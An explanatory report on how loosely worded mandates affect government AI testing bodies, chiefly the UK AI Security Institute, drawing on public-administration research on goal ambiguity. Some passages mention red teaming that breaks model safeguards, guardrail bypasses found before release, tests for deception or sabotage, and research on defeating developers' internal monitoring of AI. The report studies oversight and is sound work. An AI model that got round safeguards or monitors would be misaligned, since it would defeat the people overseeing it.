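# Vague mandates in government AI bodies and their effect on testing frontier models

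## What government AI bodies do and what a mandate contains

Government artificial intelligence (AI) testing bodies are public institutes and offices that mainly examine frontier models, the most capable AI models at a given time, for dangerous abilities and gaps in their protections. The United Kingdom and the United States announced the first ones in November 2023. Japan, South Korea, Canada, Singapore, France and the European Union, among others, now have institutes or offices that do related work. There is no agreed threshold for what counts as a frontier model. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) includes any general-purpose model whose performance is within a year of the best, and laws use other criteria.

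A government AI body's mandate is what the state has told it to do and allowed it to do. If a developer plans to release a new model in three weeks and the body asks to test it first, the mandate determines whether the body can insist on access. It also determines whether the body may test for anything that worries it or only for specific dangers, such as help with weapons and hacking, and whether it can delay the release if it finds a danger or only report it to the company. Governments wrote many of these mandates in loose terms. Loose terms may help a body keep up with a technology that changes every few months, but they may also leave it with no explicit authority to cite when a company refuses. Scholars of public administration have long studied this trade-off in older agencies.

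The testing bodies grew out of the British government's AI safety summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. On the second day, ten national governments, the EU and companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta endorsed testing new models before and after release, according to the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023). The governments planned to invest in testing "depending on their circumstances", with no binding date or budget. Britain launched its AI Safety Institute at the summit (it became the AI Security Institute in February 2025), the US announced an institute the same month, and Japan followed. Several participants at the summit argued that voluntary commitments would eventually need a legal footing, according to the UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023). A year later, the AI Security Institute wrote that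 there had been "no playbook" for what such an institute should look like. Ten institutes and offices had formed a network by November 2024, when the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) published its mission statement. The EU's AI Office differs from the national institutes in the network because it enforces binding law, as the Centre for Future Generations' *The AI Safety Institute Network* points out.

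### How an evaluation runs

An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do, how it behaves or how well its safeguards work. Safeguards keep a model from helping with dangerous requests. They consist of training that makes the model refuse and separate filters that screen users' prompts and the model's replies. *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, which staff at Britain's AI Security Institute wrote in the institute's first year, describes the work from the tester's side.

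The AI Safety Institute (2024) admitted that it lacked the capacity to evaluate every release, so it chose models by rough signs of risk, such as how much computing power had gone into training and how widely people would be able to use the model. Testers then need access to the model, and without a legal duty to provide it, the developer decides how much to reveal. Black-box access lets testers send prompts and read the replies. Grey-box access adds a partial view of the internals, such as the probabilities the model gives to each possible next word, and often lets testers fine-tune the model, which means training it further on their own data. White-box access gives testers full access to the model, including its weights, the learned numbers that determine how it behaves. Brundage and colleagues found that most outside evaluators had only black-box access at the end of 2025. A few developers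 had shown government institutes more, such as the model's written reasoning or internal company documents.

Testers also have to work out how a model might cause harm and design their tests around that. If the concern is an inexperienced attacker, the prompts should read like a beginner's. When a task would be too dangerous to test directly, testers use a substitute and ask specialists whether it is a fair one. The UK institute prepared its methods and a draft of its report before it received the model, because it had little time afterwards.

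The tests range from cheap to expensive. Automated question sets cover many subjects quickly, with another language model marking the answers against experts' rubrics, though the AI Security Institute warned against drawing strong conclusions from them alone. Agent evaluations give the model tools and a task with many steps. In a "capture the flag" exercise, for example, the model has to find something hidden in a target computer system. In red teaming, specialists try to get dangerous help out of the model or break its safeguards. Uplift studies measure how much difference the model makes by comparing people who have it with people who have only existing tools, such as a search engine. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) adds propensity tests, which look for tendencies such as deception or sabotage.

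No government body can do all of this for every model, so the UK institute planned to start with light automated tests and escalate if needed. The light tests would take a few days, or one to two weeks including checking and reporting. A worrying result would lead to another week or two of manual work. A large jump in ability would lead to full red teaming and perhaps an uplift study, which can take several weeks.

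Testers then report their findings to the developer, ideally early enough for the company to fix problems before release. If the body has no legal power, the company decides how to respond. The AI Safety Institute called itself "a secondary check", declined to label any system safe and said it was not responsible for release decisions. It planned to publish only selected results. Findings also go to national security partners and other governments, according to the UK government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet*.

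There is also no settled standard for when a test is good enough. Early in 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the parent of the American testing centre, wrote in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* that consistent practices were "only beginning to emerge". The international network, now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, has since produced its first joint guidance (NAAIMES, 2026), which leaves out safeguard testing, agent evaluations and the interpretation of results. A legislature that wants to require proper testing of a frontier model therefore has no complete manual to refer to, and somebody has to decide what counts as proper.

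### Why testers want the model early and without its safeguards

Waiting for a model's release and testing it through a subscription works badly for a government body, as Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) explain in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*. The public version has guardrails that can hide how capable the underlying model is, and query limits may keep testers from running enough trials for a statistically sound result. Timing is the bigger problem, because the public already has access to any dangerous ability that testers find after release. If the developer has also put the weights online for download, nobody can recall them.

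Testing a model with its safeguards off shows what it is able to do. When a model with safeguards refuses to explain how to grow a pathogen, the tester cannot tell whether it is unable to explain or has only been trained to refuse. Testers can find out with a "helpful-only" version, which lacks the training that makes a model refuse. Testing the release version then shows how hard it is to get past the safeguards and use that ability. Testers need both results because safeguards fail. By the time of the AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the British testers had found vulnerabilities in every system they had tested, although the effort that experts needed differed 40-fold between two models released six months apart. A thief who copies a model's weights also avoids the company's filters altogether. American testers follow the same reasoning, and in May 2026, according to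 NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, developers were frequently supplying the US centre with models that had reduced safeguards or none.

Testers learn little from even generous access if it is short. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which developers may sign to show how they meet their duties under the EU's AI Act, treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most outside evaluations. Charnock and colleagues found that the outside testers of Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, two models that the American developer Anthropic released in 2025, had about a week. On the UK institute's timetable, a week is enough for the light automated round and perhaps the start of the manual work, but not enough for an uplift study. A clean result from such a short test is weak evidence of safety, since the testers may have missed an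 ability that more effort would have revealed.

Deep access exposes a developer's trade secrets, and a model without safeguards is a hazard if it leaks. Hurel and colleagues, writing for the British defence think tank RUSI with support from Google, argue that such worries lead developers to restrict access. Their study covers testers outside government, but a public institute can also leak a model. Charnock and colleagues think that technical and contractual controls can contain most of the risk. They concede that a model may change so much during a 20-business-day test that the testers end up examining a different version from the one the public gets. How much access a government body should have is therefore open to argument. But a body that may "test models" and has no right to an early copy without safeguards can do only part of the testing.

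### Remit, powers and definitions

A mandate has three parts. The remit is the subjects and tasks assigned to the body. The powers are what the body can legally require of others, such as handing over information or a model. The definitions set the meaning of the terms in the remit and powers, which determines which models, companies and risks the mandate covers.

Any of these can be vague, in the sense that reasonable people could read it in several ways:

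- Remit: the UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) defined AI safety to include psychological or economic harm to a single person as well as harm to the whole world, and the institute's early studies duly ranged from microbiology questions to biased career advice for teenagers.
- Powers: the EU's code calls for "appropriate" access for outside evaluators, a word that Charnock and colleagues think could cover anything from black-box querying to full white-box access.
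- Definitions: the British government called the term "frontier AI" "contested" in the same paper that told its institute to work at the frontier.

The example from the EU's code concerns independent evaluators, and the AI Office has separate powers under the AI Act itself. The word "appropriate" would cause the same difficulty in either place, because a tester who asks for a helpful-only model and a developer who offers a public login can both say that the access they propose is appropriate.

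A flaw in one part of a mandate also weakens the others. For example, an unqualified legal right to demand any frontier model would be of little use against a developer who could argue that its model was not one. Under the definition that Brundage and colleagues use, an unchanged model can stop counting as a frontier model once its rivals are more than a year ahead.

### Vague, weak and unstable mandates

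A mandate can be clear and stable but still weak, and the failures that result are easily blamed on vague wording. Suppose parliament passes an act that tells an Office for Model Testing to measure whether any model above a stated amount of training computation can help a novice make one of ten listed pathogens. The mandate is clear because the act sets out the tests, and stable because no minister can alter it alone. But it is weak because the act lets developers decline to take part, and the office has no power to compel them.

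Suppose instead that the act requires developers, under threat of a heavy fine, to hand over any model that "may pose a serious risk", but doesn't define the phrase. The office has real power under a durable law, but its mandate is vague, so a developer's lawyers can spend months arguing that their model falls outside it. Or suppose that the act lets a minister settle everything by order. The minister's order names the models, the tests and the fines exactly, and the office begins work, but a new minister revokes the order after an election. That mandate was clear and strong but unstable, because a minister could change or withdraw it without legislation.

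In all these versions, the model may reach the public untested, and that result alone would not show which defect was to blame. The remedies differ, because a sharper definition of "serious risk" would help the office in the dispute over that term but not the office whose developers may decline testing.

Real bodies can have more than one defect, so descriptions of them can mislead. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes*, a study by the think tank IAPS, described the British, American and Japanese institutes as having a clear mandate and no regulatory powers. "Clear" there meant that the institutes dealt with the safety of advanced AI rather than everything that AI touches. That is a fair description of their subject, but what "safety" includes could still be quite unclear.

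Vague mandates can also be useful. The UK institute widened its tests during its first year, for instance to cover criminal misuse, and its remit was broad enough that it did not have to go back to Parliament. NIST promoted the agreements that the US centre signed with developers in 2026 as flexible, saying that their drafters wanted room to respond to further advances in AI. However, a developer in a hurry can also use the flexibility of a voluntary agreement to interpret the terms its own way.

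Whether loose wording helped or hurt a given body is a matter of evidence, and the text of the mandate supplies only some of it. A body without legal powers may get excellent access because developers want its expertise, while one with strong powers may leave them unused. Five questions cover both the text and the practice:

1. Who set the mandate, and who can change it?
2. What can the body demand of a developer, and what happens if the developer refuses?
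3. How does the mandate define its terms, above all "frontier" and "safety" or their equivalents?
4. What access has the body obtained in practice: to which models, how long before release, and with or without safeguards?
5. What did its tests find, how much of that did it publish, and what did anyone change as a result?

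## Research on agencies with vague mandates

Research on vague mandates deals mostly with American government agencies. Political scientists ask why lawmakers leave agencies so much to decide, while public administration scholars focus more on what happens inside the agency afterwards. Since the early 2000s, some of these scholars have tried to measure how vague an agency's goals are and compare that with how well the agency works. They have mostly found that agencies with vaguer goals perform worse, but some of their measures are poorly suited to AI testing bodies.

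### Why lawmakers write loosely

A legislature that wants dangerous AI models tested could write the tests into the law, but its members would have to learn a technical subject, agree on the wording and repeat the process whenever the technology changed. They could instead tell an agency to test for "serious risks" and leave the details to its specialists, which political scientists call delegation. In *Delegating powers*, Epstein and O'Halloran (1999) analysed this choice in terms of transaction costs, meaning the effort of reaching and enforcing an agreement. In their account, lawmakers weigh the effort of making detailed policy themselves against the risk that an agency will use its freedom in ways they dislike. Lawmakers delegate more when they are unsure what a policy will do, and when the executive wants roughly what they want.

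The main argument for a vague mandate in a fast-moving field is that legislators cannot be sure which dangers will emerge. Officials who work with a technology every day know more about it than legislators do, and a broad mandate lets them respond to a new danger without waiting for a new law. For example, a law written around chatbots that answer questions might not cover agents that carry out long tasks on their own.

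Party politics also affects how much lawmakers delegate. According to Postell's (2023) summary of this research, Congress tends to delegate broadly when its majority and the president belong to the same party. Under divided government, it delegates narrowly and to officials the president cannot easily control. A broad mandate may therefore show only that lawmakers trusted the administration in office at the time, and an election can end that trust.

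Some legislatures also lack the means to write more precise mandates. In *Deliberate Discretion?* (2002), John Huber and Charles Shipan compared laws on the same subject, using length as a rough measure of detail. One comparison covered American states' laws on Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes. They argued that legislatures write detailed instructions when they disagree with the executive and have the time and expertise to write them.

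Even a capable legislature may need vague words to pass a law, because members who disagree about its aim can vote for a phrase that each reads differently. Jung (2009), in *Goals, Ambiguity, and Performance in U.S. Federal Programs and Agencies*, reviews this argument and cites Regan's comparison of personal information policies in the United States and Britain. Regan described a dilemma in which clearer goals threatened more of the organisations involved, caused more conflict and narrowed the range of possible change. If that holds for AI, a legislature that rejects a vague mandate may sometimes be unable to pass one at all.

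An agency can also gain freedom that no law gave it. Daniel Carpenter's *The Forging of Bureaucratic Autonomy* (2001) is a history of American federal departments between 1862 and 1928. Officials in the Post Office and the Department of Agriculture built reputations for competence and won allies among many different groups, until politicians found it hard to refuse them. Officials in the Interior Department did not manage this. Carpenter's history suggests that an AI testing body with respected experts could get access to models even without a legal right to demand it. But the successful departments built their reputations over decades, and an AI body may have to negotiate with developers in its first month.

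### How vagueness could harm an agency

One argument against vague mandates is that they give staff no way to choose between problems when money runs short. Employees of a testing body told only to make AI safe could reasonably spend the year on bioweapons, fraud or biased hiring tools, and at the end of it nobody could say whether they had succeeded. They could report how many models they had tested, but they could have run many tests and still missed every serious danger.

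People outside the body can exploit the same vagueness. A company can argue that a test falls outside the mandate, while a campaign group can argue that the body has neglected its real job. A new minister can redirect the staff to different problems without changing the mandate's text, and the staff would have no clause to cite if they objected.

Psychologists have good evidence, reviewed by Jung, that people who accept a specific and difficult goal do better than people told to do their best. Most of this research used a single goal that was easy to count, such as "solve 62 problems in half an hour". Finding out whether a model is dangerous is not that kind of goal, so the experiments support giving clear instructions but don't show that every public task allows them.

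Pandey and Wright (2006), in *Connecting the Dots in Public Management*, looked for a similar effect in government using a national survey of managers in American state human services agencies. Some kinds of political influence were associated with vaguer organisational goals, and vaguer goals were associated with managers being less sure what their jobs required. Pandey and Wright suggest that officials who appear to be shirking may be confused by conflicting instructions from several political masters. Their evidence has an obvious weakness because the managers reported on both their organisation's goals and their own roles, and a frustrated manager might describe both as unclear.

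### Four kinds of goal ambiguity

In earlier surveys, government managers rated their organisations' goals about as clear as business managers rated theirs, which was hard to reconcile with the view that government goals are unusually vague. Chun and Rainey (2005), in *Goal ambiguity in US Federal Agencies*, used official documents instead of surveys. They defined goal ambiguity as the leeway that an organisation's goals leave for interpretation, divided it into four kinds and measured each in 115 US federal agencies.

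Mission comprehension ambiguity is the difficulty of understanding and explaining an agency's mission. Chun and Rainey measured it with the Gunning fog index, a readability formula that gives higher scores to text with long sentences and long words. This is their crudest measure, since "Keep people safe" would score as very clear even though an employee could not tell from it what to do first.

Directive goal ambiguity is the leeway in turning a general mission into instructions for specific actions. The measure is a ratio:

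directive ambiguity = pages of regulations the agency has issued ÷ pages of statute it administers

One measure of directive ambiguity divides the pages of regulations an agency has written by the pages of statute it operates under, so an agency with 500 pages of regulations and 50 pages of statute would score 10. The reasoning is that an agency with a vague law has to write more rules to make the law usable. Lee (2006), in *The Political Environment of Public Organizations*, notes that Kenneth Meier introduced the same ratio in 1980 to measure an agency's power, because vague statutes leave officials more policy to make. A high score can therefore indicate either confusion or freedom. The ratio also correlated only weakly (0.29) with another measure of directive ambiguity, based on the detail in agencies' budgets.

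Evaluative goal ambiguity is the leeway in judging whether an agency is making progress. The Government Performance and Results Act of 1993 required federal agencies to publish plans and reports with performance indicators. Chun and Rainey measured this ambiguity as the share of each agency's indicators that were subjective or counted only workload. For an AI testing body, "models tested this year" would be a workload indicator, while "dangerous flaws that developers fixed before release" would come closer to measuring results. This measure has better support than the others. A second coder's scores for a sample of agencies correlated at 0.91 with the originals. Among 24 agencies whose plans Congress's audit office had graded for clarity, more evaluative ambiguity correlated with worse grades at 0.52.

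Priority goal ambiguity is the leeway in deciding which of several goals comes first. Chun and Rainey counted each agency's long-term goals and annual targets, put the two counts on a common scale and averaged them. The score measures how many goals an agency has, but not whether anyone has ranked them, so an agency with 20 strictly ranked goals would get a higher ambiguity score than one with five unranked goals.

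### Ambiguity and performance in federal agencies

In a second paper, *Goal ambiguity and organizational performance in US Federal agencies* (2005), Chun and Rainey compared the ambiguity scores with a 2000 survey of federal employees. They used the employees' answers to measure four aspects of performance, which were managerial effectiveness, customer service orientation, productivity and work quality. After controlling for many other characteristics, they found that agencies with more directive or evaluative ambiguity did worse on all four. Priority ambiguity was associated with worse ratings only for managerial effectiveness.

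Mission comprehension ambiguity showed the opposite pattern. Jung reports that agencies with harder-to-read mission statements got better ratings for managerial effectiveness and customer service. This is only weak evidence in favor of vagueness, because the fog index used to measure this ambiguity captures how difficult the prose is, and a long technical sentence can be precise.

One strength of the design is that the ambiguity scores came from documents and the performance scores from employees, so unhappy staff could not have produced the correlation by rating both badly. But employees were judging their own workplaces, and they may not know whether their agency's work has any effect outside the agency.

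In *Extending the Theory of Goal Ambiguity to Programs*, Jung (2014) studied individual programmes rather than whole agencies and replaced the staff survey with official ratings. The ratings came from the Program Assessment Rating Tool (PART), a questionnaire of about 30 questions that the White House budget office used under President George W. Bush. Examiners scored each programme from 0 to 100 on its purpose and design, planning, management and results, and results counted for half of the overall score.

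The article reports negative relationships between ambiguity and performance, and Jung's 2009 thesis gives detailed figures for 767 programmes. Jung measured three kinds of ambiguity:

- Target ambiguity was the share of a programme's objectives that had no concrete target. The average was 31%.
- Time ambiguity concerned how clearly the objectives specified the period they covered.
- Evaluation ambiguity was the share of objectives that measured output, such as inspections carried out, rather than outcomes, such as accidents prevented. The average was 48%.

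Target, evaluation and time ambiguity were all associated with lower overall ratings. When target ambiguity rose by one standard deviation (a measure of how widely programmes differed), the rating fell by about 0.30 standard deviations. The falls for evaluation and time ambiguity were about 0.12 and 0.08. Target and evaluation ambiguity were also clearly associated with lower scores on results alone, but Jung could not distinguish the effect of time ambiguity from zero. These relationships are modest, as many programmes with clear targets did badly and vague targets did not rule out doing well.

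This comparison risks being circular, because one of PART's questions was whether the programme's purpose was clear. Jung replies that target ambiguity correlated only weakly with the design score, which included this question, and that precise targets also make failure easier to see. This reply is reasonable for the design score but less convincing for results, because examiners marked a programme down when it lacked solid evidence of success, and a programme without targets has trouble producing such evidence. Jung may therefore have partly measured programmes' ability to prove success rather than success itself.

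Jung also measured performance by the rate at which 97 agencies achieved their programmes' stated goals, which did not depend on the examiners' scores. More ambiguity of each kind was again associated with worse performance. This strengthens the finding, although agencies that choose easy targets would also score well on this measure.

### Competing goals

An agency can have several clear goals and still not know what to do when they conflict. The Minerals Management Service regulated offshore drilling in the United States, promoted energy development and collected revenue from it. After the Deepwater Horizon oil spill in 2010, Interior Secretary Ken Salazar blamed the agency's "three distinct and conflicting missions" and divided them among separate organisations.

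Carrigan (2018), in *Unpacking the Effects of Competing Mandates on Agency Performance*, tested this explanation on a broad set of federal agencies. Agencies with more programmes performed worse, largely because they were more likely to have to support and restrain the same people or companies. Their staff were less certain about priorities, which helped to explain the poorer performance. Carrigan argues that the number of tasks matters less than whether they conflict. An AI body that must help domestic developers to grow and also expose the dangers of their products has such a conflict, while one that tests models for both hacking and bioweapons does not.

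Carrigan's earlier doctoral thesis, *Structured to Fail?* (2012), which covers 144 agencies and 1,062 programmes, also uses PART's results scores to make a related comparison. The 38 agencies that combined regulation with other work averaged 47.9 out of 100, against 56.9 for the other 106. The gap was about 9.5 points after Carrigan controlled for agencies' funding and political leanings. In the mixed agencies, 29% of staff strongly agreed that they knew how their work related to the agency's goals, compared with 32% both in agencies that only regulated and in those that did no regulation.

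The thesis also gives reason for caution about PART, because agencies with more conservative leanings scored higher. A political difference about as large as that between the Labor and Interior departments went with an 11-point difference in score. The Bush administration ran the ratings, so its preferences may have influenced them. Carrigan's controls make it less likely that politics explains the gap between mixed and other agencies. Still, the 11-point difference is larger than that gap, and Jung's work on programmes relies on the same ratings.

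When an agency has competing goals, staff may neglect the lowest ones if managers rank them, and teams may stop coordinating if managers separate the work. Even so, Carrigan's formal model in *Clarity or collaboration* (2017) showed that combining competing missions can be better than separating them when the underlying tasks depend on each other. This could well apply to AI, where people who help a company strengthen its safeguards may learn things that make them better at testing those safeguards.

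### How far the findings apply to AI testing bodies

These studies compared agencies or programmes that already differed in many ways, rather than changing an agency's mandate and observing the effect, so a hard problem could cause both vague goals and poor results. Chun and Rainey's data make this plausible, because agencies with more complex policy problems had more directive and evaluative ambiguity. Jung controlled for the type and size of programmes, their budgets and the agencies that ran them, but had no direct measure of how difficult the work was. Testing frontier models is difficult even under a clear mandate, so a clearer law might improve performance less than the correlations suggest.

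The measures also cover only goals, which correspond roughly to a body's remit, and do not show whether its powers and definitions are clear. Counting an agency's annual targets, for example, shows little about what happens when a law leaves "frontier model" undefined.

Directive ambiguity is particularly hard to apply to AI institutes. Most of them do not issue regulations, so the ratio of rules to statutes would be zero for an institute with a founding statute, which would make its mandate look as clear as possible. For an institute without one, the ratio would be undefined. The concept still makes sense, since testers need to turn a general mission into a list of tests. But the finding that directive ambiguity was associated with worse ratings on all four measures comes from agencies that write rules under laws, and it may not hold for researchers who negotiate with companies.

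Ambiguity also varies with an agency's age and type of work. In Chun and Rainey's data, as Lee summarises them, older agencies had less directive ambiguity than younger ones but more priority ambiguity. Their instructions may have become clearer with experience while politicians kept adding tasks. Agencies without regulatory duties had less directive and evaluative ambiguity than regulators, but more priority ambiguity. A new AI institute that does not regulate might therefore start with few goals and collect more over time. Its small size could help, because 50 people can settle their priorities in a meeting, but each new task would take a larger share of the staff. Lee's summary does not show whether being small helps, since size had no significant relationship with any kind of ambiguity.

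Political attention may be a bigger problem. In Lee's analysis of the 115 agencies, those that received more attention from Congress, the president and the news media had more evaluative and priority ambiguity. Some legal protections, namely governing boards, fixed terms for leaders and required qualifications, seemed to weaken the link between congressional attention and priority ambiguity. None of the protections that Lee examined weakened the link between presidential attention and priority ambiguity. AI attracts much attention from heads of government, and an institute that a minister created without a statute is unlikely to have even these protections.

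Findings about performance are the hardest to apply to AI testing bodies. High staff ratings of an agency's productivity don't show whether its tests missed a dangerous ability in a model. Krause (2025), in *Obtaining Comparable Measures of Organizational Performance*, points out that existing measures of agency performance often have conceptual and measurement problems, and that events outside an organisation's control can make it look bad. A testing body with excellent staff would look bad if developers refused to share their models with it.

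The findings on evaluative and priority ambiguity are probably the most useful for AI bodies, because any organisation can have trouble defining success or choosing between tasks, whether or not it writes regulations. Evidence on directive ambiguity, and on vague powers and definitions, has to come mainly from the AI bodies themselves.

### What each side would expect to see

The arguments for and against vagueness lead to different expectations about an AI testing body.

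| Situation | If vagueness helps | If vagueness harms |
|---|---|---|
| A new danger appears | Staff start testing for it under the existing remit and keep up their important earlier work | Staff wait for instructions, or add it to a growing list while older tests lapse |
| A developer offers only limited access | Staff use their expertise and the loose terms to negotiate more over time | The developer insists on the narrowest reading, and access stays limited |
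| The technology outgrows a definition | Officials update their working definition and carry on testing | Companies and officials argue about which models the definition covers while the models reach the public |
| The body has to show what it has achieved | Staff develop their own measures of results, such as flaws fixed before release | Staff report activity, such as the number of models tested |
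| A new government takes office | Staff fit its priorities into the broad remit and keep their core tests | Ministers redirect the body without changing the law, and staff abandon useful tests |

A weak or unstable mandate could produce several of the same outcomes as a vague one. The best evidence that vagueness hindered testing would be a record showing that people argued over what the mandate meant and then delayed, narrowed or dropped a test. Good evidence that vagueness helped would be a case where staff began a useful test that a more specific mandate would have ruled out.

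Both sides could also be right about the same body at different times. Research on delegation suggests that lawmakers write broad mandates when they trust the executive, and developers may similarly trust a new institute's early staff. A vague mandate would then work well at first, but cause trouble when a new government wanted something else or a test threatened to delay a valuable release.

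## The UK institute: a broad remit without legal powers

The British government created the AI Safety Institute through a policy paper, *Introducing the AI Safety Institute*, which ministers presented to Parliament in November 2023, rather than through an act of Parliament. Ministers could therefore open the institute on the day they published the paper. They have since renamed and moved it without changing a law, and they could close it the same way. The institute has tested more than 30 models, but it has never had a legal right to see one before release.

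### What the founding paper settled

The UK government gave the institute the mission to "minimise surprise to the UK and humanity" from rapid advances in AI. Staff would start by testing advanced systems, doing basic research on safety, and sharing information with governments, companies, academics and the public. The government expected these jobs to change with the technology. It also named four subjects for early tests, and expected to add more: abilities that help people cause harm, effects on society, the strength of safeguards, and the risk that humans lose control of a system. Even a system built for one task could qualify for testing if it had a high potential for harm.

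This remit seems broad enough to allow any test for AI risks. It is hard to tell whether the institute has fulfilled its mission, because nobody can count the surprises it has prevented. In Chun and Rainey's terms, the mission has high evaluative ambiguity.

The government was much clearer about what the institute could not do. It wrote that the institute "is not a regulator", and that an evaluation was not a pass/fail test and set no conditions for releasing a model. The institute's access to models depended on a pledge that leading companies had made to its predecessor, the Frontier AI Taskforce, which the government had announced in April 2023. The companies had promised the Taskforce "priority access" to their systems, and the government said only that it would seek the same access for the institute. It wanted companies to act on risks that governments identified, but did not require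 them to. Developers also had no obligation to give the institute access, so they could refuse testing without relying on vague wording in its mandate.

The institute sat inside the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. The Taskforce had also been looking for ways to use AI in public services, but the government left that work with the department's policy officials. The testers therefore avoided the kind of conflict between tasks that Carrigan linked to poor performance, because they didn't have to promote the technology they were testing.

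### From safety to security

The institute became the AI Security Institute on 14 February 2025, according to a note on its *Fourth progress report*. Its founding paper had already covered cybercrime and weapons, and had put both safety and security in scope. The OECD's *AI Security Institute (formerly AI Safety Institute, AISI)* (2026), a policy database entry, nonetheless lists AI-enabled cyber threats and hostile uses of AI as additions, which makes the change look like a broader mandate. Ian Hogarth, the institute's chair, said in remarks reported by Brian Sims that the focus had been on security from the start, and he described a new criminal misuse team and closer work with the national security community as the next stage.

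The meaning of "security" did change. In 2023 the government defined AI security as protecting AI systems from attackers who might disrupt or steal them. By 2025 ministers were using the word to mean protecting the public from people who misuse AI. Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, spoke of "those who would look to use this technology against us". The founding paper gave only working definitions, so nobody had to amend them.

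The institute's publications are a better guide to its remit than either of its names. Most subjects on the AI Security Institute's list of posts from 2024 to October 2026 appear both before and after the renaming. Staff tested models for cyber, chemical and biological dangers in spring 2024 and were still publishing on these subjects in 2026. The institute invited applications for grants on "systemic" AI safety in October 2024 and announced 20 recipients in April 2025, after the renaming. It also continued to research how chatbots influence people, with studies of persuasion, flattery and the political information that voters get from chatbots.

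Other work was new or much larger. From 2025 the institute published research on how AI could help criminals, and later on child sexual abuse material and fraud. It also paid for more research on alignment, which means getting models to behave as their developers intend. By February 2026 its Alignment Project was funding 60 projects, with £27 million from the institute and its partners. Despite its new name, the institute also did work that had little to do with security. In the same month, it published a pilot study with the government's new Future of Work Unit on how much AI raised workers' productivity.

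Bias seems to have disappeared from the institute's work. The founding paper listed biased outputs and discrimination among the things to test, and one of the institute's early studies examined biased career advice. None of the posts it has listed since the renaming is about biased outputs, and the research areas on its website do not include bias. Staff may have done some work on bias that the institute chose not to publish.

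Because the institute's remit was loosely worded, bias testing could lapse without anyone repealing a clause, just as easily as new work could be added. People who want the institute to concentrate on catastrophes will welcome that. But if the institute had had a statutory duty to test for discrimination, somebody would have had to justify dropping the tests.

### Access by agreement

The institute reported in February 2024, three months after its launch, that it had begun testing models before release. According to Computer Weekly, the Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee was concerned by reports in Politico that the institute could not get some developers' models. The committee asked the next government to identify any developer that had refused, according to Mark Rowe in *MPs on AI*. The MPs regarded refusal as a breach of what companies had agreed at Bletchley Park, but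 it broke no law, so the penalty they sought was publicity. Because they were still asking for names, their report does not show which companies had refused, or whether some had only offered less than the testers wanted.

The institute's access then improved. By the end of 2024, it and its American counterpart had published the results of joint pre-release tests of an Anthropic model and an OpenAI model. By July 2026, the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, had told Parliament that the institute received early access to recent "core frontier models" from three companies, according to eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026).

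| Company | Arrangement, as the institute describes it | Known access before release |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | "Ongoing voluntary" collaboration on model security (September 2025) | Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 2024, an early version of Claude Opus 4.5 in 2025, Mythos 5 and Fable 5 in 2026; on the minister's list |
| OpenAI | "Ongoing voluntary" collaboration on model security (September 2025) | o1 in 2024; on the minister's list |
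| Google DeepMind | A research memorandum of understanding that expands earlier work (December 2025) | On the minister's list |
| Microsoft | Collaboration on high-risk capabilities, safeguard testing and societal resilience (May 2026) | Not on the minister's list |

These descriptions list the subjects of each collaboration but include no deadline for handing over a model, no minimum testing period and no promise of a version without safeguards. They also don't specify what happens if a company declines. The minister's phrase leaves room for a company to decide that a specialised model, or one that only its own staff use, is not "core".

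Voluntary access can also go further than a right to test finished models. The AI Security Institute says it has "privileged access" to companies' development approaches, and in July 2026 it published early lessons from trying to defeat the systems that developers use to monitor their own AI internally. This sort of cooperation would be difficult to write into law in advance.

If a company refuses, the institute can wait for the release and test the public version, which has the disadvantages that Charnock and colleagues describe. If the developer has published the weights, testers can download them without permission, and the institute has tested open models such as GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro. Staff can also complain to ministers or publish what they know, but they cannot fine the company or delay the launch.

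A company that cooperates with the institute still decides whether to release its model. In the House of Lords on 16 June 2026, a peer said that the institute had found ways around the guardrails of Fable 5 and Mythos before their launch, and that Anthropic had released the model anyway. The peer asked for a statutory power to delay or prevent dangerous launches. In the transcript, Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the minister confirmed that the institute had tested both models and described the government's advice to British companies, then returned to the role of existing regulators without addressing the request. The exchange does not show how serious the flaws were or whether Anthropic fixed any of them before release. If the peer's account is right, early access let the institute learn about the flaws but gave it no say over the release, as the founding paper intended.

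A foreign government can also cut off access. On 12 June 2026 the US commerce secretary ordered Anthropic to suspend all foreign nationals' access to the same two models, according to RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier*. Anthropic could not separate foreign users from American ones at short notice, so it disabled the models for everyone until the US lifted the controls on 1 July, according to researchers at the University of Surrey. The British testers had already finished their pre-release tests, but a Commons committee warned the following month that the UK might not be able to rely even on its allies for access, according to the Oxford Martin School's *Oxford researchers warn Parliament that the UK cannot rely on access* (2026). The Surrey researchers recommend that governments negotiate guarantees with each other, because commercial contracts gave users no protection in June.

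### Money, staff and connections

The institute has unusually good resources for a body without legal powers. Its website lists £66 million a year in funding, over £15 million for grants and more than 100 technical staff. In May 2024, the institute had just over 30 technical researchers. It also has priority access to public computing facilities worth more than £1.5 billion. The founding paper promised to continue the Taskforce's 2024–25 level of funding every year until the end of the decade, provided the institute could show it still needed the money. No statute protects that promise, and ministers decide whether the institute has met the condition.

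These resources help to explain why companies cooperate. When a developer lets the institute in, specialists attack its safeguards without using its own staff's time, and the developer can fix the problems before customers find them. Xander Davies, who leads one of the institute's red teams, says in The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) that after the team passes its results to the company, "They try to fix it, report something back to us".

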